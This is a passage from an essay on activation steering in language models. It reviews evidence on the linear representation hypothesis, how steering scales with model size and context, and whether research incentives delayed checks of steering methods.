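Citing the older critics would have strengthened another of Tan and colleagues' arguments. In an appendix, they point out that most evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from testing a direction on inputs like those used to find it, and they cite five works from 2022 and 2023 as examples. The hypothesis is that a single direction works everywhere, but these tests show only that the model is roughly linear near those inputs, much as a short stretch of a curved road looks straight. They say every continuous function is roughly linear in this local sense, though strictly the function must also be smooth enough to have a slope.

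The critics of word analogies had already tested the broader claim on word vectors. Their way of measuring agreement between offsets could also have helped Tan and colleagues partly explain why some behaviours were so hard to steer, as Braun and colleagues did the following year. Of all the omissions in these reference lists, this one is the most likely to have delayed a result.

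## Whether larger models and a new architecture made old results irrelevant

Language models work differently from word vectors and image generators, and some of the differences should make directions more reliable. An author who thought these differences made the older criticisms irrelevant would have had a good reason to leave them out.

### The case for starting again

Classic word vectors assign one vector to each word. "Bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverside or a financial institution, so any offset computed from it mixes the two meanings. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes a new vector for each word from the text so far, and can represent the two meanings separately. If word offsets disagreed partly because each vector blended several meanings, differences between activations should agree better. The exclusion rule also no longer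 matters, because the rest of the network turns the changed activations into text, without a search for the nearest word.

The GANs that Shen and colleagues edited generate images from a vector of 512 numbers. They learn to handle only vectors from one fixed distribution, so a vector far outside it is unlike anything in training. A transformer language model instead keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, at each position in the text, and every layer reads the sum and adds its own result. Steering adds one more vector to a sum that already contains dozens, so moving too far along a direction might be less of a problem than in a GAN.

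The residual stream is also wider, with 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2 model. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.044 for 512 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096, so unrelated concepts should overlap less. But a lack of dimensions was not the main cause of entanglement in faces. The directions for older and male overlapped about eleven times as much as random directions typically would, partly because the two attributes occurred together in the training photographs, and a wider space does not change that.

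Being able to write contrasts as prompts is a bigger advantage. White mostly had to use the photographs already in CelebA, whereas a language-model researcher can write both halves of a pair. Zou and colleagues used a template to ask the model to consider the amount of a concept in each example. They found that this worked even with unlabelled examples, while vivid examples without the template sometimes failed. Careful prompts can cancel many of the correlated attributes that spoiled the smile vector, but only those the writer thinks of.

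There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions in language models. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used a simplified mathematical model of next-word prediction to show that the training objective and gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights, together favour linear representations of concepts. Some of their predictions held in LLaMA-2. This supports the existence of directions, which the critics of word analogies had not denied.

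### The argument from linear representation

Turner and colleagues asked why steering should work at all, since adding numbers in the middle of most programs' calculations would produce nonsense. They answered with the linear representation hypothesis and cited the success of linear probes as evidence. They considered their own results stronger evidence, because a probe shows only that information is present, while steering shows that the model uses it. They were also surprised that combining activations from separate prompts could produce sensible text, and took this as further support. These findings are good evidence that a love–hate direction affects the model on the prompts they examined, but much weaker evidence for their working hypothesis that the direction stays about the same across many other inputs.

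Zou and colleagues suggested that neural representations are "becoming more well-structured". They cited word vectors, a 2017 model with a single neuron that tracked sentiment, a chess program that had acquired human chess concepts, and vision models that separated objects without labels. If they were right, the old failures might disappear as models improved. But these examples are successes from very different systems, and none is a measurement of how structure changes with size. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) still listed it as an open question whether larger models are more likely to have linear representations of the "king" and "queen" kind.

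Panickssery and colleagues did more to check linearity for each behaviour. They plotted the activations along the two main directions of variation and looked for separate clusters of answers with and without the behaviour, which appeared about a third of the way through the network. They recommended such plots for judging whether a dataset would give a good steering vector. However, two groups can form separate clusters even when the differences within individual pairs point in different directions.

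The distinction that Tan and colleagues drew between local linearity (near the inputs used to find a direction) and global linearity (everywhere) matters for steering because of how a small push affects the output. Let g(h) be the gradient of the target answer's lead at activations h. Adding αv then changes the lead by about

α g(h) · v

Local linearity guarantees this approximation only for small steps from h, while global linearity requires g(h) · v to be about the same for every input. Suppose v is (1, 0), and the gradient is (2, 1) for one question and (−1, 3) for another. Each unit of strength then raises the lead by 2 on the first question and lowers it by 1 on the second, even if the model is perfectly linear around each.

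The concept score of Kim and colleagues already allowed a direction's effect to vary between pictures, because it measures only the share of pictures for which g · v is positive. For small steps, subtracting that share from 1 gives the share of inputs that Tan and colleagues would call anti-steerable. Turner and colleagues hoped that a direction would have roughly the same effect on every input, even though their network was more complicated.

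Tan and colleagues added that even global linearity might not be enough for steering, because people may not have names for the concepts that a model represents linearly, or the difference in means may fail to find those concepts.

### The same behaviours in different models

Tan and colleagues compared the steerability of their 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, which differ in size, architecture and training data. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.769 under the original prompts and 0.586 under changed ones, and they concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in ranks that the models have in common, which is 59% under the original prompts and 34% under the changed ones, so "mostly" fits the original prompts better.

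*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found a similar pattern for simple factual concepts, such as which continent a country is in. Billa applied the model's final output step to its intermediate layers and counted how often the top word was already correct. The best layer's score predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Scores from Gemma-2-2B predicted steering in two larger models from other developers almost as well (0.85 and 0.88). Concepts that are hard to steer in one model therefore tend to be hard to steer in others.

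Agreement between individual differences also predicts steerability at different model sizes. In each of the three model families that Bhattarai and Alhanai tested, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.08 lower in the larger model than in the smaller one.

All these models are transformers trained to predict text, so their similarity can't show that a GAN would behave the same way. Their similarity does make the choice of transformer a less likely cause of failure than the behaviour being steered or the examples used to find the direction.

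Whole methods carry over less well. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network):

- **DoLa** compares the predictions at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. It does not change the activations.
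- **Function vectors** come from prompts with worked examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. Researchers add up the average outputs of selected attention heads and then add the result to the activations for a new prompt without examples.
- **Task vectors** also come from worked examples, but they replace the activations at one layer.

Of the study's three methods, only function vectors use addition, and none uses a difference in means. The study is therefore indirect evidence about the steering vectors in the founding papers.

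DoLa's developers had tested it only on the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models. On one measure of TruthfulQA accuracy, DoLa improved two models, left five unchanged and made three worse. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for the oldest Llama model and fell from 44% to 39% for the largest Qwen model.

They tested the other two methods on 11 tasks and compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy after reading five worked examples. The table gives the share of model-task pairs that reached each level.

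| Method | At least 50% of the five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, usual settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because they use the best layer for each combination. Even with the best settings, function vectors failed to reach half the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of cases.

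Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture, including the number of layers and attention heads, the width, the vocabulary size and the type of attention. They found no clear pattern. One model, Gemma 2 9B, did behave very differently internally, but it was also trained in an unusual way, by learning from another model's outputs.

These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, who studied which behaviours are easier to steer, not how well a method works overall. But they weaken the case for treating older systems as fundamentally different. If a method can work in one transformer and fail in a similar one, success in GPT-2-XL is also a poor guide to success in Llama.

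### Model size

Task vectors worked more consistently in larger models. Da Silva and colleagues tested them in seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, and they worked reasonably well in all seven. The evidence on ordinary steering vectors is mixed.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering weakened with size. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues on models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and summarised the peak effect as

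0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where x is the size in billions. The formula gives 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller ones. A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through three points, which makes this weak evidence for a general law. They also tested only refusal.

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a range of personality traits and safety-related behaviours. The peak effect was about the same in both, but steering helped at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one. Larger models may therefore just need stronger steering, in which case comparing models at a single strength would make the larger ones look harder to steer.

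Hao and colleagues concluded that larger models are also more resistant to damage from steering, because the larger model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. But the judge of coherence was the same 70-billion-parameter model without steering. Their test of general knowledge seems to point the other way. At a strength of 2, a vector made from 89 examples raised the smaller model's score by 3.7% but lowered the larger model's by 8.4%.

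The way steering strength is measured may explain some of these conflicts. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters toward concepts such as Paris. With unadjusted vectors at a fixed layer and strength, the probability of the target word seemed to rise steadily with model size. But the length of an unadjusted vector varied from 12% to 27% of the length of the activations, with no clear relation to model size, so a strength of 1 changed the activations by a different proportion in each model.

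Wu, Zhao and Chen then set the strength as a fraction of the activations' length, and used some of the concepts to choose the layer and strength for the others. They measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words about the target relative to words about an alternative, such as Tokyo. This effect grew by 0.31 with each doubling in model size, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73. Over the whole range of sizes, that interval corresponds to anything from a fall of about 0.5 to a rise of about 3.3. A rise of 3.3 would be large, since the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model was 4.9, so the results are compatible with either no trend or a large one.

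The choice of layer and strength could also create an apparent decline. With one hand-picked setting, the share of concepts that passed their tests was 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% in order of model size. With settings chosen using other concepts, it was 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

Billa reports the clearest improvement, in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models share the same training data, in the same order, which makes them unusually suitable for comparing sizes. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average gain in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Billa used unadjusted vectors and measured the target word's probability, so part of this trend could be the artefact that Wu, Zhao and Chen describe. But the average score on Billa's output test, which involves no steering, also roughly doubled, from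 0.055 to 0.118. Both that score and the number of steerable concepts levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and most of the concepts were still hard to steer.

These studies test only models with publicly downloadable weights and at most 72 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so there is little public evidence about steering in the largest commercial models.

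### Failures that come from context

Activations that depend on context should help with ambiguous words like "bank", but they also allow a failure that static word vectors could not have, because what a direction represents can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed written conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them.

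In one conversation, the model played a character that described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, the classifier tended to label true answers about chakras as false and false ones as true, though it still worked on general science questions. Lampinen and colleagues had tried to prevent such reversals by including examples in which a user declares "opposite day" and the model gives wrong answers on purpose. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the model had apparently played a part.

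They also steered the model with a different direction, taken just before it answers. In an empty conversation, this direction made "yes" more likely for the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. After a conversation about whether the model is conscious, steering had roughly its original effect. In terms of the gradient, the chakra conversation changed h and therefore the sign of g(h) · v.

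The classifier's reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little. Lampinen and colleagues could not tell whether size was the cause or whether the smallest model was worse at using context. Either way, the result is the opposite of what we would expect if directions simply became more stable as models grew.

Smaller changes of context also make steering less effective. Hao and colleagues wrote 540 questions resembling real user requests, and found that vectors made from multiple-choice questions had no obvious effect on either model's answers. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that the effects of 36 vectors for writing traits dropped significantly when the task changed to summarising or writing emails. Combining up to four vectors worsened both the traits and the coherence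 of the text, whichever method was used.

### Which failures came back

The table groups the main failures by whether they changed between the older systems and language models. This grouping is a judgement, because the studies used different measures.

| Failure | Older systems | Language models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example is not enough | Arithmetic with single faces was unstable | Vectors from one pair did the most damage to general knowledge (Hao and colleagues) | None |
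| Individual differences disagree | Word offsets were far from parallel | Low agreement went with reversed effects (Braun and colleagues) | None |
| A good classifier gives a poor direction | The difference in means was better for correcting image classifiers | The difference in means was better for steering toward truthful answers | None |
| Correlated attributes enter the direction | Removing smiles added male features | Prompts cancel many of them, but badly matched examples bring them back | New form |
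| A strong push does damage | Faces lost their identity | The intended effect peaks and then falls | New form |
| The effect depends on the answer letter | No counterpart | The bias remained after balancing the letters (Tan and colleagues) | New |
| The text becomes incoherent | No counterpart | High strengths produce repetition or gibberish | New |
| A conversation reverses the effect | No counterpart | Steering on chakra questions changed sign (Lampinen and colleagues) | New |

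In the general-knowledge test by Hao and colleagues, a vector from a single pair cut the smaller model's score by 30.7% and the larger model's by 60.0%. The damage shrank quickly as they added examples, though results settled down only at around 80 to 100. Using more examples had also worked for Radford and colleagues, who found three faces enough.

Strong pushes cause damage differently in transformers. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. If a steering vector is at right angles to the activations and c times as long, rescaling shrinks the original activations to 1/√(1 + c²) of their size. They lose 3% when c is 0.25 and 68% when c is 3. A strong vector can therefore leave little of the information the activations carry about the text. This fits the findings of Wu, Zhao and Chen and of Bas and Novak that the effect rises with strength,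 peaks and then falls.

Incoherent text has an additional cause. A GAN produces a picture in one pass, but a language model generates each word based on the ones it has already produced, so one bad word can make the following words worse even if the steering strength stays the same.

Someone who relied only on the older work in 2023 would have missed the three new failures but would have known to look for the first five. The advice to compare a method with a simple baseline applies to any architecture, because it concerns how the method is tested.

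Neither Turner and colleagues nor Zou and colleagues argued that the known failures no longer applied. If they believed the new architecture had solved these problems, they did not say so.

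## Whether research rewards favoured demonstrations over checks

The founding authors may have left the old failures untested because testing seemed too poorly rewarded to be worth the time, even if they did not believe that language models had solved them. In that case, rewards could have delayed the checks of steering. Rewards less easily explain why researchers would have missed warnings that were already published, because the people who published them had worked under much the same rewards.

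### Selection and disclosure in Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues disclosed that they had selected the contrast pairs and completions they printed, but they put the first three completions for each vector in a public notebook. They also fixed their text-generation settings before the experiments began. One setting later looked unusual, so they asked an outside researcher, who did not know the values they had used, to find good settings for the unsteered model. Their examples still worked with the researcher's settings, and with two more random seeds.

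Their appendix shows three failures. A vector made from "Love" alone, without subtracting "Hate", left the model as insulting as before. The wedding vector produced broken sentences at a strength of 100. A vector meant to make the model scream after the word "goose" produced gibberish.

Readers can use the notebook to correct for the choice among completions, but not for the choice among contrast pairs, because the paper doesn't report how many pairs failed. Suppose only one pair in five gives a good vector (an invented figure). Someone who tries ten pairs still has an 89% chance of finding at least one good vector, and someone who tries sixty will find about twelve, which is how many Turner and colleagues thought showed a distinct ability.

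Selected examples are enough to show that a single pair can steer a model. But Turner and colleagues also hoped that steering would be more reliable than prompting, and reliability depends on how often it works. They knew about a weakness and described it, but didn't tally failed pairs, which would have taken little effort. This fits the explanation that research rewarded demonstrations over checks. It isn't conclusive, because people exploring a new technique often keep no tally, whatever the rewards.

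Turner and colleagues later gave up some of their strongest claims about Activation Addition. In one version of the paper, they claimed the best results so far at reducing toxic text and at turning negative film reviews positive. For ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, they ran more standardised comparisons and added prompts from an abusive message board. They concluded that Activation Addition was not the best method at either task. The table shows the results for toxicity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text, so a high value suggests unnatural writing.

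| Method | Toxicity, standard prompts | Toxicity, message board | Perplexity, message board |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.127 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
| Activation Addition | 0.101 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| Best competing method | 0.090 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

Steering turned positive film reviews negative 40% of the time, compared with 27% for prompting, though the steered text was less fluent. The revised abstract adds "sometimes" to the earlier claim that steering preserves performance on unrelated tasks.

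Turner and colleagues attributed the change to stronger competitors and their own new tests. The prospect of peer review may also have contributed, in which case the wish to publish encouraged checking.

### Methods tested on their own datasets

*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post about work at two research groups, KASL and UCL DARK, argues more broadly that researchers mostly tested each steering method on datasets made for that method, where it did well, and often skipped the datasets from earlier papers. The post describes the studies by Tan, Pres and their colleagues as its writers' own work, so it summarises those critics' case and is not independent support for it.

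Their example is a comparison by Madeline Brumley and colleagues of two methods that extract vectors from worked examples. In-context vectors were better at changing a model's general behaviour, and function vectors were better at narrow tasks such as translation. When the task was to change a text's sentiment, function vectors pushed the model in the wrong direction. Someone who tested each method only on tasks that suit it would have concluded that both work well.

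The complaint that researchers tested steering on datasets they had made themselves does not fit all the founding papers. Li et al. and Zou et al. both used TruthfulQA, which others had built, and Turner et al. used public collections of film reviews and toxic prompts. Before *AxBench*, there was also no common test of steering across many concepts, so researchers who made their own datasets may have had little choice.

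The post recommends shared benchmarks, more realistic tests and more effort to find and publish failures. It also recommends reporting how much steering damages a model's general abilities, which many papers had left out or measured too leniently. Turner and colleagues had already done some of this in 2023 by printing failed examples and testing general knowledge.

### How demonstrations and checks fared

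The table compares five reliability studies with the two founding papers, which Alexander Turner co-wrote. A workshop is a smaller event attached to a conference, usually with lighter review.

| Work | Kind | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Demonstration | Forum post, May 2023; still a preprint on a co-author's website |
| Panickssery and colleagues | Demonstration | Preprint, December 2023; ACL main conference, August 2024 |
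| Tan and colleagues | Check | ICML workshop, July 2024; NeurIPS main conference, December 2024 |
| Pres and colleagues | Check | NeurIPS workshop, December 2024 |
| Braun and colleagues | Check | ICLR, 2025 |
| Hao and colleagues | Check | ICLR workshop, 2025 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | Check | ACL main conference, July 2025 |

Panickssery and colleagues posted their paper on 9 December 2023. Tan and colleagues presented the first careful check of the method only about seven months later, a few weeks before the original paper appeared at ACL, the main conference for language research. At least two of the five checks reached a main conference, while the best-known early demonstration apparently did not. The table leaves out checks that reviewers rejected or that nobody wrote up, so it can't show how hard it was to publish one.

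Research may still reward demonstrations more than checks. ACL gave the paper by Panickssery and colleagues an Outstanding Paper Award and a second award for work on ethics, bias and fairness. In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked it tenth among the most influential papers from that conference. But influence is a poor measure of how much a field values checking, because people who use a method cite the paper that introduced it, even if they value careful tests just as highly.

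Attention on forums is also hard to interpret. The May 2023 post about steering GPT-2-XL has 439 points and 98 comments on *Activation Engineering*, a page that collects forum posts. Nina Panickssery's August 2023 post about steering sycophancy has 69 points and 20 comments. Both posts were demonstrations, so a striking demonstration did not guarantee a large audience.

The study by Tan and colleagues, *AxBench* and *Steering off Course* shared no authors with the founding papers. The rewards explanation predicts this, but outsiders eventually check most methods anyway. The critics did not oppose steering, either. Daniel Tan later co-wrote *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey that suggests steering may offer more effective and flexible control than prompting or fine-tuning.

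### A negative result from a founding author

Turner and Mark Kurzeja reported a failure of their own at Google DeepMind. They had trained steering vectors to make Gemini 1.5 models choose more correct answers on TruthfulQA. In the first version of the smaller model, a vector trained on 256 questions raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions in the prompt raised it by 4. After an update to the models, accuracy was 92.6% with the vector and 95% with prompting, and the project ended.

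They had chosen a trained vector because the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which had worked on Gemini 1.0, did not seem to work on Gemini 1.5. They also withdrew a result in which their vectors had seemed to help the model recognise made-up answers, because a labelling error had reversed the correct answer to every question in that test. They now doubted that the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA measures truthfulness at all. If they are right, a shared benchmark alone would not have protected the founding papers from misleading results.

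Turner called the outcome "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptic whose views had predicted it better. In a comment, Turner wrote that the most painful part was losing a bet, and that everything became easier after admitting the mistake. This is good evidence that at least one founding author was willing to publish a negative result about steering. But Turner and Kurzeja published the result on a personal website and a forum, and one report cannot show how many other teams left similar results unpublished.

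Negative results have also appeared at conferences. ICML's 2026 website lists *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, which states in its title that a steering method for reducing reasoning errors transferred poorly to another model.

### Proposals to reward checks

Complaints about what machine-learning research rewards are older than language-model steering. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised four habits, including presenting speculation as explanation and failing to identify which part of a new method produced the improvement. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argued that judging papers mainly by predictive performance gives researchers the wrong incentives.

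In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the large conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards. They argued that reviewers often see little value in a critique because they don't care about the work it criticises, and that other reviewers have ties to that work and oppose the critique. Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote the paper, had also co-written *Representation Engineering*.

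Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged relying partly on anecdotes and personal experience. In one case, a researcher found that a new training method had outperformed only a badly tuned competing method. The researcher reported this on social media but never wrote a paper, believing that the field would not value one. In another case, which involved only one pair of papers, a published critique received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

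They also discussed three objections:

- **Conferences already accept important critiques.** One critique from 2021 re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, and won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that some of those papers were six years old by then, and that the field had already wasted time and resources on them.
- **The track would attract petty or hostile papers.** They proposed that reviewers reject minor complaints, and that the original authors have a chance to respond.
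- **Refutations can be wrong.** In a recent case, researchers had to revise a refutation after finding errors in their own experiments. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted strict review, with the original authors taking part.

The history of steering lends some support to the first objection, since Tan and colleagues and Da Silva and colleagues both published at main conferences without a special track. But Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted conferences to link each critique to the paper it criticises. Such links could have made a real difference to steering, because anyone looking up the 2013 paper on word arithmetic to cite it might have come across Linzen's objections.

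NeurIPS has taken a smaller step by making a challenge to reproduce published results an official track of its 2026 conference. *MLRC 2026*, which announced the change, acknowledges that machine learning does not easily reward such studies, because they do not propose new architectures or beat the best existing results. The challenge began in 2018, so the new track may not be a response to the 2025 proposal.

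NeurIPS's reproducibility track would have done little for the founding steering papers. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires submissions to concern work published in 2025 or later and to be accepted first by a separate journal. The organisers describe the arrangement as an experiment. They welcome attempts to extend a result to new settings, which would cover a study like that of Tan and colleagues. Linzen's critique would fit less easily, because he disputed the common interpretation of the analogy scores, not their reproducibility.

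### Delayed checks and missed warnings

Some evidence suggests that rewards delayed checks. Turner and colleagues did not count their failures, and Panickssery and colleagues did not report how many questions their vectors pushed the wrong way, though they had the data. Li and colleagues counted reversals but reported the figures only in an appendix. We would expect all three choices if authors gain more from a clear success than from a measured failure rate. But the delay was short. The first large test of steering on individual questions came about 14 months after the May 2023 forum post, whereas Linzen's baselines and Gonen and Goldberg's critique each took about three years.

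Rewards do much less to explain why steering researchers missed the older warnings. Lipton and Steinhardt complained about standards in 2018, in the middle of the period when most of those warnings appeared. Corrections were also hard to find in research on word vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a 2014 paper by Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov on vectors for whole documents, which had nearly 14,000 citations by mid-2025. Mikolov later said publicly that his co-author's results in it were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from scattered comments online. If similar rewards did not stop earlier researchers from publishing warnings, rewards alone cannot explain why steering researchers failed to use them.

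A preference for novelty could have given both the people demonstrating steering and the people checking it little reason to search for precedents, because an author gains more by reporting a failure as new than by reporting it as a repeat. Tan and colleagues did claim to be first, and Wehner and colleagues call representation engineering "a novel paradigm". But these claims are weak evidence of a motive, since Tan and colleagues also had something to gain from finding the older critiques.

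Researchers working on concept removal also wanted publications and citations, yet they kept using the test from 2019. It helped them promote new methods, because passing it showed an advantage over earlier ones. Developers of new steering methods similarly competed for higher scores on *AxBench*. Researchers may therefore be willing to run a check if it can show that a new method is better than earlier ones.

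Steering had no such contest in 2023, which helps explain why its developers ran so few of the older tests. The lack of a contest does not explain why they cited the smile vector and the word analogies but none of the five criticisms. They could have read a short critique from 2016 in an afternoon, and its advice would have improved their methods.
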